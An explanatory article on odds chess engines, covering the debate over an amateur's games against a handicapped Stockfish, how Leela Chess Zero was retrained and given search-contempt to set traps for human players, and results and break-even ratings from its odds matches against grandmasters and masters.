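### Whether the result was obvious

Some critics thought the experiment would have been uninformative even if Stockfish had been a fair opponent. One wrote that it gave essentially no information about any important question because chess differs too much from the real world, and a later reviewer found it obvious that a weaker side can win with enough advantages. A defender agreed that the outcome was close to what one would have assumed. He still thought it was worth checking, because he would have changed his mind if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming deficit, and because few experiments in this area are as easy to run.

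The exact result was not obvious to everyone. One commenter had written down predictions that gave titotal a 1% chance of winning at queen odds, 0.2% against Stockfish without its bishops, and 0.1% at rook odds. He thought Stockfish would have to give up both a queen and a rook for the match to be even. He was badly wrong about the queen and the bishops, and too pessimistic about the rook.

He explained that he had imagined an ordinary 1100-rated player playing ordinary chess. The human had changed his whole approach to suit the handicap, which Stockfish could not do. That made the games a contest between a strong specialist and a weaker but more adaptable opponent. He reasoned that if the human's greater adaptability helped him, a real skill gap of the same size would take more material to offset.

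He and Branwen both suggested having a weakened copy of Stockfish play a full-strength copy that starts with fewer pieces. This would remove the difference in adaptability and allow thousands of games. But the commenter himself saw that the result might depend on how the program is weakened. A copy with a shallower search finds nothing that the full version misses, while a copy that plays an occasional random move makes a different kind of mistake.

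### A prediction and a later review

The critics also made a testable prediction. lc proposed training a model on the large archives of online games to predict the next move of a player with a given rating, then choosing the engine's moves based on that player's likely replies. He expected such an engine to exploit human weaknesses in odds games far better than any then available. Branwen agreed and called experiments like this one a lower bound on what a suitable engine could achieve.

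Engines trained for odds games soon appeared, including LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without its queen. One commenter offered to bet that titotal couldn't score anywhere near 90% against it. Another commenter, rated around 2100 on Lichess, had beaten Stockfish 16 at rook odds on his first try. He needed more than 50 attempts to beat LeelaQueenOdds once in games of one minute plus one second a move, though he was competitive at three minutes plus two seconds a move. He didn't say how fast he had played Stockfish, so the comparison isn't exact, but playing without a queen is about twice the handicap of playing without a rook.

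*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects amateurs' games against a related version, also reports that LeelaQueenOdds nearly always beat its author. It warns that such records probably make the engine look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder setting, while those who keep losing play on. The results against titled players are harder to dismiss. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers more than 400 games that international masters and grandmasters played against an odds engine at three minutes plus one second a move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came close to an even score, winning 20 to 14.

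In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, one reviewer wrote that LeelaQueenOdds had "severely undermined" the main result of titotal's post, and voted against including it among the year's best. Another agreed that the post had been wrong but still liked it because commenters had correctly predicted that a much better odds engine was possible. He couldn't tell which of the two defects mattered more, since the engine that beat grandmasters had fixed both.

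It is fair to call the threshold "undermined", but the games are still data on how one amateur rated about 1100 fared against Stockfish 14, an engine not built to give odds. They also support the modest claim that a large enough lead beats a stronger opponent, which was never really in doubt. They can't show that an extra queen is enough for an amateur against any engine rated 3549, because that rating comes from games with equal material and is little guide to how well a program plays without its queen.

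## How an engine is made to win from behind

In a lost position, every move loses to perfect replies, so Stockfish had little to guide it when it played without its queen. One move can be better than another only if it makes the opponent more likely to make a mistake. Setting a trap is riskier in a level position, because a player whose trap fails can lose a game they could have drawn.

Suppose a player must choose between a quiet move and a trap (the numbers are invented). Most replies to the quiet move are good, and the opponent makes a mistake 5% of the time. Only one reply to the trap is good, and the opponent misses it 30% of the time. Any mistake lets the player win. If the position was level, a good reply to the quiet move leads to a draw, while a good reply to the trap wins for the opponent.

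| Position | Move | Expected score, perfect opponent | Expected score, fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Quiet | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Level | Trap | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lost | Quiet | 0 | 0.05 |
| Lost | Trap | 0 | 0.30 |

In the level position, the trap is worth playing only if the opponent misses the right reply more than 52.5% of the time. In the lost position, the trap scores six times as much as the quiet move, although the two moves are equal against perfect play.

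A player who starts a queen ahead rarely loses the whole advantage through one mistake. If the odds giver needs the opponent to make three mistakes and gets ten chances in a game to cause them, quiet moves produce enough mistakes in 1.2% of games, while traps do so in 62%. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that traps are abundant even in grandmaster games.

Almost all engines ignore the mistakes an opponent is likely to make. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program that taught itself to evaluate positions, explains that this is because relying on mistakes is risky. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but doesn't profit from an opponent who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that opponent until they notice and switch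 to scissors. A player who is a queen down has much less to lose from being exploitable.

Programmers tried to model particular opponents long before odds engines existed. *CogniPlay* (2025) credits Jansen with an early attempt, which used statistics about how the opponent searches. It also notes that all such methods need a lot of knowledge about the game. Online archives now hold enough human chess games to supply that knowledge.

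### How Leela chooses a move

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a neural network with a tree search. According to its *Alphazero Primer*, the network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these numbers to look ahead from the current position, which is the root of the tree. Each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again.

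The search grows this tree one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the root and follows a line of moves to a new position, which the network evaluates. The search then adds the evaluation to the running average of every move on that line. Developers call the positions nodes and measure the effort spent on a move by the number of nodes searched.

At each position the search has to decide which move to follow next. In *Search-contempt* (2025), Joshi gives the rule, which comes from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The search follows the move with the highest value of

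average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits the move has had, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well. The second gives a chance to moves that the network considers likely but the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns, the averages count from the opponent's side. When the search ends, Leela normally plays the move with the most visits.

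Early in the search, the network's probabilities largely determine which moves get visits. As a move collects visits, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on average results. The search then concentrates on the best moves it has found for both sides, so a long search comes close to assuming that the opponent will play perfectly.

### Wins, draws and losses

The first change was to the output of Leela's network, and it was unrelated to odds chess. Until 2019 the network gave one number for the result, counting a draw as half a win. The developers replaced that number with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

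An expected score of 0.10 can describe a quiet position with 20% draws and 80% losses, or a sharp one with 10% wins and 90% losses. Leela's old network couldn't distinguish them. The developers first used separate win, draw and loss probabilities in March 2020, in a setting that made draws more or less valuable. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that this setting had little effect on the openings Leela chose.

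### Contempt

The same post introduced contempt, a setting that makes an engine choose moves assuming the opponent will make mistakes. The user enters the rating gap between the two players, and Leela shifts its win, draw and loss probabilities in favour of the stronger player. Another setting adjusts these probabilities for how accurately both sides are likely to play.

A simplified rule, which isn't Leela's own, shows why the three probabilities matter here. For a rating gap of 500, the Elo formula multiplies the ratio of wins to losses by about 18. The simplified rule assumes that the ratio of draws to losses is multiplied by the square root of that, about 4.2. The quiet position then has 51% draws and 49% losses, for an expected score of 0.26. The sharp position has 66% wins and 34% losses, for a score of 0.66. The two positions had equal expected scores before the adjustment, but the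 sharp one is far better against a weaker opponent.

The developers used contempt in their first public odds bot, which started each game without one of its knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) lists the strengths the bot assumed as 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human. These settings worked, though most of the bot's opponents were much weaker than 2800.

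The grandmaster Matthew Sadler commentated on this version's match against the Czech grandmaster David Navara. Sadler (2024) wrote in *GM David Navara* that finding the best moves matters much less in odds chess than creating and keeping tension. Leela often gave up another pawn or two when it was already a knight down. It used its pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces, and it sometimes exchanged pieces when this left the opponent with passive ones.

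Navara won the match. He had prepared by playing through more than 250 games, and he had recognized his opponent's strategy and switched to one that countered it. His rules were to keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock.

Contempt changes how Leela evaluates the position at the end of each line, but not how its search picks the moves that lead there. The modelled opponent therefore plays each line like a strong engine, and its fallibility affects only the evaluation of the final position. The developers warn that Leela still finds tactics that a player of the assumed strength would miss.

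The network itself was a second problem, which no contempt setting could correct. It had been trained on ordinary games, and it played worse the more pieces the developers removed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes positions without bishops, where the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected weak points in its pawn structure that a bishop would normally cover.

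### Networks trained on odds games

The developers next retrained the network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first version, which was trained on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (December 2025), Kaufman wrote that each odds network had needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Starting from a strong existing network kept the number down; he thought training from scratch would take millions.

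The imitation players were networks trained on human games, of which Maia is the best known. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that Maia predicts the exact move a person will play up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. A weakened ordinary engine would have been a poor substitute, because an engine learning to set traps needs to see the mistakes people really make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that limiting an engine's search depth can match people's results without matching their moves.

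In the training games, the odds giver always played the same colour. A developer called lucario6607 explained why in the same discussion as Kaufman. The network learns to give odds with one colour and to play like a person with the other, so its move probabilities on the opponent's turns are guesses about what a person would do. When the search examines a trap, the natural but wrong reply therefore starts with a high probability. Retraining made Leela familiar with positions where a piece is missing and also gave it a model of its opponent.

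Leela no longer needed the contempt setting to identify positions that are difficult for people. It also needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves, and it could now play with several pieces missing.

The resulting style looks strange. Leela will retreat a knight to avoid an exchange even when this worsens its position, and it chooses pawn structures few people have experience with. When the Leela Chess Zero project offered a prize for beating the bot that gives a queen for a knight, Kaufman noted that Leela often aimed for closed positions, where the human could hardly make progress without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. As in the drift model, a long game gives the receiver more time to lose the lead.

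Leela's opponents can also exploit this style. Players in the challenge found it fairly easy to draw, since Leela would usually repeat moves when still far behind. In the discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082 posted three draws at rook odds. He gave up his winning chances in these games by blocking the position and then moving a knight or his king back and forth.

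### Search-contempt

Unusually, the odds-trained networks played better with more search only up to a point, then got worse. The developers therefore limited Leela to about 800 nodes a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

A long search steers Leela away from traps because it finds the replies that refute them. Suppose Leela considers a trap with one good answer, which people seldom find. In a short search, most visits go to the natural replies, because the network gives them high probabilities, and the trap looks promising. A longer search finds that the rare answer works, sends more and more visits to it, and lowers the trap's value. Eventually every trap looks refuted, and Leela plays like an ordinary engine. The limits on search fit this explanation, because a larger handicap makes for an even game against a weaker person, who will miss answers that even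 a fairly short search finds.

Joshi's solution, which the bots adopted in late February 2025, was to let Leela search longer while the modelled opponent stays fallible. Search-contempt works as follows:

1. At Leela's own turns, the search always uses the ordinary rule, however long it runs.
2. At the opponent's turns, it uses the ordinary rule until the position has had a fixed number of visits.
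3. It then records what share of those visits went to each reply and freezes the shares.
4. On every later visit, it draws the opponent's reply at random from the frozen shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

After the freeze, the probability of a reply is n/L, where L is the fixed limit and n is the number of visits the reply had received by then. With an infinite limit, the method is the same as ordinary search.

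Suppose the limit is 40 visits and Leela is evaluating a trap. When the shares freeze, 24 visits have gone to a natural capture, 12 to a natural retreat and 4 to the one good answer, so these replies keep shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If further search gives Leela an expected score of 0.5 after either natural reply and 0 after the good answer, the trap is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An ordinary search would eventually put nearly all its visits on the good answer and value the trap close to 0. Search-contempt can use thousands of extra visits to find how to punish the natural replies, without making the opponent any better at avoiding them.

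*Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, which Joshi wrote under the name amjshl, describes the limit as roughly the number of nodes the odds receiver searches, so the limit should be higher for a stronger receiver. The suggested setting for queen odds is 28. Kaufman said the limit in use in April 2025 was 40, which he estimated to be the level of a fair opponent at queen odds.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The last column gives the difference between the two win rates in rating points, with each win rate treated as an expected score.

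| Nodes searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, search-contempt | Difference in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% | about 110 |
| 800 | 35% | 58% | about 160 |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% | about 450 |

With ordinary search, going from 800 to 20,000 nodes lowered the win rate from 35% to 25%. With search-contempt, the same increase raised it from 58% to 82%. Joshi does not name the opponent or give the number of games. The gap between 25% and 82% at 20,000 nodes is too wide to be luck in a test of any reasonable size. The fall from 35% to 25% would be convincing with about 200 games at each setting and weak with 50. However, the developers had already been limiting the search because more of it lowered the win rate.

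Joshi estimates the gain against people online at about 150 points. An earlier write-up of *Search-contempt*, which Joshi posted as amjshl, gave a range of 100 to 200. The 150-point estimate is close to the difference at 800 nodes and far below the one at 20,000, but the comparison isn't exact because the online figure covers several bots and human opponents of many strengths.

### The cost of assuming a weak opponent

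A low limit sometimes makes Leela blunder. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player reported that the queen-odds bot occasionally made a one-move blunder soon after the opening. Kaufman thought the limit of 40 was the likely cause, since a bot that starts without its queen has to assume its opponent will play fairly weakly to have any chance of winning. If the real opponent sees a reply that the modelled one misses, Leela loses more material.

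Joshi's games between copies of Leela with equal material show the same drawback more clearly. With ordinary search and settings for the strongest play, only about five games in a hundred were decisive. With a limit of 1, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1, which Joshi attributes to weaker play. In one game with a limit of 5, Leela pushed a pawn instead of playing a move that would have kept the position level. The network rated the resulting position as level, but the correct evaluation was equivalent to an expected score of about 9%. This is the trap in the level position from the opening example.

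lucario6607 later reduced the problem by dividing the visits at the opponent's turns. Some still follow the ordinary rule, which catches most of the blunders, while the others draw from the frozen replies, and the share of frozen replies grows as the search continues. Even so, he wrote that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. One idea for fixing this comes from an attack on the Go program KataGo. The human-like network would run its own small search at each of the opponent's turns, without access to what Leela's search had already found.

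### Training or a better opponent model

Kaufman called the odds-trained networks "much stronger" than contempt alone, and he called search-contempt a "major boost". Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test of the training. It compares two knight-odds matches against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela scored 25% against Navara with contempt alone and 80% against Awonder Liang with an odds-trained network. The difference is about 430 rating points, nearly three times the online gain from search-contempt.

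But these results come from only six and ten games, so chance could easily account for 170 points in either direction. The opponents also differed, and Navara's careful preparation may have widened the gap. Later networks brought smaller gains. In July 2025, Kaufman judged a new queen-odds network to be only a bit stronger, and in December a larger one gained about 50 points against other bots.

Even if the first retraining was the largest single step, familiarity with the missing piece may not be the reason, because the training games changed both the starting position and the opponent. Separating the two effects would require training a second network on the same odds positions against an opponent that doesn't play like a person, and nobody in the project has reported doing so. The queen-for-knight bot uses a network trained for rook odds, yet it beat nearly every master who tried it. Exact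 familiarity with the handicap is evidently not essential, although the trouble with missing bishops shows that some familiarity is needed.

Joshi's table compares search methods, presumably with the same network in both columns, and suggests that search-contempt helps more when the engine searches longer. It adds about 110 points at 100 nodes, where the network's predictions of human replies still guide most of the search, and about 450 at 20,000 nodes, where ordinary search has largely overridden those predictions. Training supplies most of the knowledge of how people go wrong, and search-contempt prevents a long search from discarding it.

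It's also unclear how much of this knowledge is specific to human opponents. One forum member suggested that the bots' tricks work well against humans but probably not against other engines. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disagreed. He argued that the side giving odds should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because they increase the other side's relative lead. In the team's tests, the odds bots did far better than any normal engine against bots trained on human games. He thought the same was "clearly true" against traditional engines, though to a lesser extent. He gave no figures. If he is right, part of the skill is knowing how to play against any weaker opponent, and an engine could learn that part without training on human games.

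In either case, "skill" in these contests includes knowing how the opponent is likely to err. A normal chess rating hardly measures this, because it comes from level games between engines, where assuming a near-perfect opponent works well. Searching more positions can even make an engine stronger in normal chess but weaker at odds. The Leela developers' rule of thumb is 50 rating points for each doubling of thinking time, so going from 800 to 20,000 nodes should add about 230 points in normal chess. In Joshi's test at queen odds, the same increase lowered the ordinary search's rating by about 80 points.

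## Where engines and strong players break even

Before Leela had any odds settings, Komodo was the engine that gave handicaps to grandmasters. It played Nakamura in 2016 and the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in 2018. A knight was clearly too much for it to give a grandmaster in 2020, when it lost 5–1 at those odds to the Australian David Smerdon. By the Elo formula, scoring one point in six means Komodo performed about 280 points below Smerdon's rating.

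Leela's public matches began in 2024, and their results depend heavily on the time limit. A limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds after every move. Games at roughly that speed are called blitz. Bullet games are shorter, rapid games are longer, and classical games give each player an hour or more.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time limit | Score (human first) | Leela's performance against the opponent's rating |
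|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 | 147 below |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 and others | 4.5–9.5 | 130 above |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 | 44 below |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 | 492 above |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 | 338 above |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 | 130 above |
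| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn | Level |

### Knight odds against grandmasters

Navara played Leela before it had an odds-trained network. Sadler recounts that Navara won the first two games easily at 5+3, then shortened the time control to give Leela better chances. At 3+2 he won four games, drew one and lost one. At 3+1 he drew one game and ran out of time in the other while trying to hold on to scattered pawns.

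Liang, rated 2687, faced the new network under terms given in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024). The games would start at 10+5, Liang could ask for a different time limit after every pair, and the first to win six games would take the match. Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. He drew four and lost six of the ten games at 3+2, and won one and drew three of the four at other limits. Leela's performance rating was about 2930 at 3+2 and about 2600 in the rest, though four games are too few to show much about the size of the difference.

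The project concluded that even strong grandmasters now needed more time, and it arranged eight games at 60+30 with Benjamin. He was 60, a three-time American champion rated 2473, with a peak of 2620. He had advised IBM on Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, follows the match game by game. Benjamin won the first two by steering for closed, symmetrical pawn structures, which have long troubled engines. In the fourth he was winning but repeated moves for a draw. In the fifth he miscalculated, losing a piece and the game. He then played safe, taking draws by repetition in the sixth and seventh while ahead in material. Leela saved the last game from a losing endgame.

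Benjamin's 4.5–3.5 win gives Leela a performance rating of 2429. With only eight games, the 95% range is wide, from about 2260 to 2580. The rating may overstate Leela's strength, because Benjamin was protecting a match lead and had a winning or much better position in at least four of his five draws.

After the first day, the developers raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes a move, or from about one second to a second and a half. Leela scored three points in the remaining five games. Kaufman thought the higher limit might have helped but said the improvement could be a coincidence. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, pointed out that with the lower limit Leela had also lost twice at 15+10 to a Lichess player well below master level. Kaufman also thought Leela struggled without its queen's knight and held its own without its king's knight,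 though the difference was half a point over four games of each kind.

Results at blitz speed soon became lopsided. Blass found that international master Mario Villanueva, rated 2454, had lost 169 of his last 177 games at knight odds, most of them at 3+2, and won two. In the same discussion, Kaufman reported that Caruana, then second in the world rankings, had scored half a point in nine games.

In May, Nakamura scored 12.5% against LeelaKnightOdds. He won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen, including ten in a row. Kaufman (2025) reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win. He thought Nakamura could improve somewhat with more preparation and less talking to his audience, but noted that Nakamura regularly wins online tournaments while talking.

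### A rook instead of a knight

Kaufman suggested that a rook would be the right handicap for Nakamura against Leela at 3+2. Nakamura lost the match 9.5–4.5, even though he started each game a rook ahead and also moved first, as White, in eight of the fourteen. Kaufman reported that Nakamura was surprised because he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The project had moved Leela to a faster graphics card between the matches, which Kaufman thought helped modestly.

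Leela's lead over Nakamura fell from 338 rating points to 130, so the step from a knight to a rook, along with the extra first moves, was worth about 210 points to him. Chance could typically move that figure by 135 points either way, so the two matches alone can't rule out that the step was worth nothing. A gain is what one would expect, and its modest size is consistent with Kaufman's view that a rook is only slightly more valuable than a knight at the start of the game.

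### Jerusalem, November 2025

Nearly all of those games were fast and played online. Nineteen players met at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025 to play Leela at the much slower time control of 90+30. Most used real boards and entered their moves on Lichess when they were ready. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing at the club ruled out help from another computer. Blass organized the event and paid for part of it, as he had for a similar one some years earlier in which Komodo gave knight odds. Leela moved at blitz speed and ran on Kaufman's two home computers, one of which handled up to twelve games at once.

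There were two rounds and 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds. Two lower-rated players received two knights in the first round. In the second, players who had beaten Leela received only a knight, and one player who had lost had the odds increased to two knights. The 17 players who received a rook had FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166 weighted by games. They included two international masters, three FIDE masters (the next title down) and four national masters.

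Leela won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, for a performance rating of 2321. The 95% range for its true expected score, based on the spread of the individual results, is 58% to 84%, or a performance rating between about 2220 and 2457. The players avoided defeat in 42% of the games and won 16%.

Leela Chess Zero gives the results against titled players separately. Subtracting them from the total gives the results against everyone else.

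| Opponents at rook odds | Games | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Other players | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | about 2210 |
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |

Leela thus performed about 200 points better against the stronger group. Kaufman says this is normal for the odds bots and attributes it to early draws. Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50%, so it often allows a draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. He argues that weaker players accept these draws while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem results don't show this pattern, since titled players drew 29% of their games and the others 21%. The groups are so small that chance would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time.

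The players' ages are another possible explanation. Twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do. If the players were 80 points stronger than their ratings, Leela's performance rating would rise to about 2400. If the untitled players were more underrated than the titled ones, the difference between the two groups would also shrink.

In the five human wins, the players played well and found ways to simplify into winning endgames. One had a queen against a rook and still needed a long fight to win. Leela's 18 wins mostly came from complicated tactics rather than obvious blunders. Kaufman thought a master would normally see these tactics with enough time, but Leela kept the position so chaotic that people eventually missed something. It typically wore down its opponent's lead until one serious mistake made the game close, then won through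 smaller mistakes.

Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on how much their moves lowered their winning chances according to Stockfish. No human won with an accuracy below 97%. Some drew with scores as high as 94%, and some lost with 90 to 92%, even though they had an extra rook and made few mistakes by ordinary standards. These figures make the task look a little harder than it was. Second-best moves barely lower the winning chances of a player who is far ahead, so anyone who keeps a large lead gets a high accuracy almost automatically.

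The other handicaps produced only seven games. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against the top-rated international master. With two knights missing, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. One draw resulted from a computer crash in a level position that was probably too hard for the human to hold, and counting it as a win for Leela raises the rating to 1813. Three of the five games were against children of 12 or 13, and Kaufman suspects the break-even point against established adults is closer to 2000.

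### A queen for a knight

In March 2026, the project looked for the limit at blitz speed by offering $300 to the first titled player to beat a bot that gave up its queen in return for one knight. The player needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had to score more than 50% over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At first, the slowest time controls allowed were 3+0, 2+1 and 1+2. After 300 games against strong players, Leela had scored over 86%, so Kaufman allowed 3+1.

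International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the new limit. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster who has been rated above 2700, won the prize with a total of 20–14 after a losing first day. The next best was the international master Felix Xie at 25–32. Two others scored around 30%, and according to Leela Chess Zero, nobody else came close. Xiong said that playing many earlier bullet games against the bot that gives queen odds had helped him.

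Xiong's 20–14 score corresponds to a performance about 60 points above Leela's. An evenly matched player would do at least that well over 34 games fairly often, and the chance that someone does is higher when several players try. The result is good evidence that a player of Xiong's strength can compete evenly with Leela at this handicap, but weaker evidence that he was the favourite.

The stated break-even point also depends heavily on the rating list. For the same games at 3+1, the bot's performance was 2614 in FIDE classical ratings, 2582 in FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. At the faster time limits, its performance was more than 100 points higher on every list.

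On 21 March the project opened a second challenge, in which Leela plays without either of its knights and only at 3+0. The prize was for the first player to reach an overall plus score with at least ten wins. Kaufman called two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, and expected that the winner would again need to have reached 2700 or played blitz at that level. He chose 3+0 because the international master Kacper Drozdowski, whose Lichess blitz rating is above 2900, had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

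### Break-even points by handicap and time limit

The table lists these results on FIDE's classical scale. The measured figures are performance ratings from the games described, and the estimates are Kaufman's. His queen-odds figures date from April 2025, and later versions of the bot are somewhat stronger.

| Handicap | Time limit | Measured | Kaufman's estimate | Games behind the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
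| Queen | 1+0 | – | about 2850 | – |
| Queen | 3+2 | – | about 2350 | – |
| Queen | 10+5 | – | about 2150 | – |
| Queen for knight | 3+1 | 2614 | – | over 400 |
| Two knights | 90+30 | 1743 | about 2000 | 5 |
| Rook | 3+2 (mostly) | 2909 | – | 59 |
| Rook | 45+30 | – | about 2500 | – |
| Rook | 90+30 | 2321 | about 2400 | 31 |
| Knight | 3+2 | about 2930 | – | 10 (Liang) |
| Knight | 60+30 | 2429 | – | 8 (Benjamin) |
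| Knight | 45+30 | – | about 2700 | – |
| Knight | 90+30 | – | about 2600 | – |

The blitz figure for rook odds comes from 59 games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, played after the February 2025 upgrade. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. This figure is almost the same as the blitz figure for knight odds only because Liang played an older version at knight odds. When top-50 players later scored 4% at knight odds, Leela performed about 550 rating points above them. If they averaged 2714, as the players in the rook games did, the break-even point was near 3270, higher than any human has ever been rated. This estimate is very rough because the score was so close to zero, but a score that low rules out anything near an even match.

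Kaufman's 2400 for classical rook odds is above the measured 2321 but well within its margin of error, and a young, underrated field would account for the difference. His 2600 for knight odds has weaker support. He said the win over the international master in Jerusalem confirmed it, but a single game can't confirm a rating, and the Benjamin match implied a figure nearly 200 points lower. Leela had improved since that match, mainly through search-contempt, so 2600 is a reasonable guess, though nobody has tested it in a proper match. He would add about 100 points to both figures for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row.

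Given Leela's rating, which VnExpress puts above 3600, a rook offsets about 1,200 rating points in classical chess and a knight about 1,000. The knight's value matches Kaufman's 2008 estimate for a receiver near international-master level. titotal's results put Stockfish's break-even point at about 1700, which makes the rook worth far more, around 1,850 points against an engine rated 3549. Both engine ratings come from games against other engines, and titotal's figure comes from one amateur, apparently playing without a clock. But the two engines are close in strength in normal chess, and the gap of 600 or 700 points between their break-even points is too large for those problems alone to explain. The same extra rook offsets a much larger rating difference against a strong engine that isn't built to give odds.

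### What thinking time is worth

At rook odds, Leela's performance was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games, a difference of 588 points. According to Leela Chess Zero, the usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better at 90+30 than at 3+2, so odds games seem to widen the gap.

Leela stops searching at a fixed number of nodes and moves at about the same speed under any time limit, so a longer limit gives only the human more time to think. In a 70-move game, a player has about 4.6 seconds a move at 3+2 and about 107 seconds at 90+30. That is between four and five doublings of thinking time, so 588 points over the whole range comes to about 130 points per doubling. The Leela developers' rule of thumb for engines in normal chess is 50 points per doubling.

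Kaufman's estimates for queen odds suggest that extra time helps the player most at very fast time controls. Going from 1+0 to 3+2 lowers the break-even rating from 2850 to 2350, or about 210 points for each doubling of the total time in a 70-move game. Going from 3+2 to 10+5 lowers it by another 200 points, or about 130 per doubling. At 1+0 the player has less than a second per move, and some of the difficulty is moving the mouse quickly enough.

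The extra seconds after each move are especially valuable in long games. Beating the queen-for-knight bot took more than 70 moves on average, so changing the limit from 3+0 to 3+1 gave players nearly 40% more time. They also always had at least a second for each move in the last stage, when many had to convert a small lead. At 130 points per doubling, 40% more time should be worth about 60 points. Leela's performance fell by more than 100, but most people had already practised at the faster limit, which would also have helped them.

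More time helps the receiver because Leela can win only if the receiver makes mistakes. A player with a minute to think can check whether a natural capture allows a trick, or find the exchange that leaves a simple endgame, but a player with four seconds has to trust the natural move. In Navara's fourth game, at 3+2, his objective advantage did not decrease, but he spent so much time keeping control that he had very little left when Leela broke through in the centre. He was still winning then, but only with precise moves, and he lost. In a level game between two people, the opponent would have been short of time too.

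Extra thinking time can substitute for extra material. If Kaufman's 200-point difference between knight and rook odds is right, moving from blitz to classical chess helps the player receiving odds about three times as much as getting a rook instead of a knight. A grandmaster rated 2600 has almost no chance with an extra knight at 3+2, but by Kaufman's estimates has an even match with the same knight at 90+30.

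Chance alone makes the 600-point figure uncertain by about 140 points either way, so it is compatible with the usual 500. The two groups of players also differed greatly, with the world's best grandmasters in one and mostly juniors in the other. If the juniors were underrated, the true classical performance was higher and the gap smaller. Kaufman has also said, more loosely, that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as an ordinary 2200 player at 30+10, which also implies a difference of several hundred points.

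### How far to trust the figures

Most of the data come from blitz, which some critics don't accept as a test. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that players far too easily overlook simple things at such speeds, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players won't play many slow games for modest prizes. The risk of undetected cheating also rises with the time limit, whereas engine help is usually fairly obvious in blitz. He suggested estimating the figure for slow chess by subtracting several hundred points from a blitz performance. That is sensible as a rough guide, but the size of the subtraction is based largely on the one comparison at rook odds.

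The players also choose whether to take part and when to stop. Nakamura planned to play only three games at knight odds but continued because he wanted a second win. If he had stopped then, his score would have been 33% instead of 12.5%. Many online games are casual, and some people move too fast or resign too early. Prize matches avoid part of this problem, but they attract players who are unusually good at blitz or have practised against the bots.

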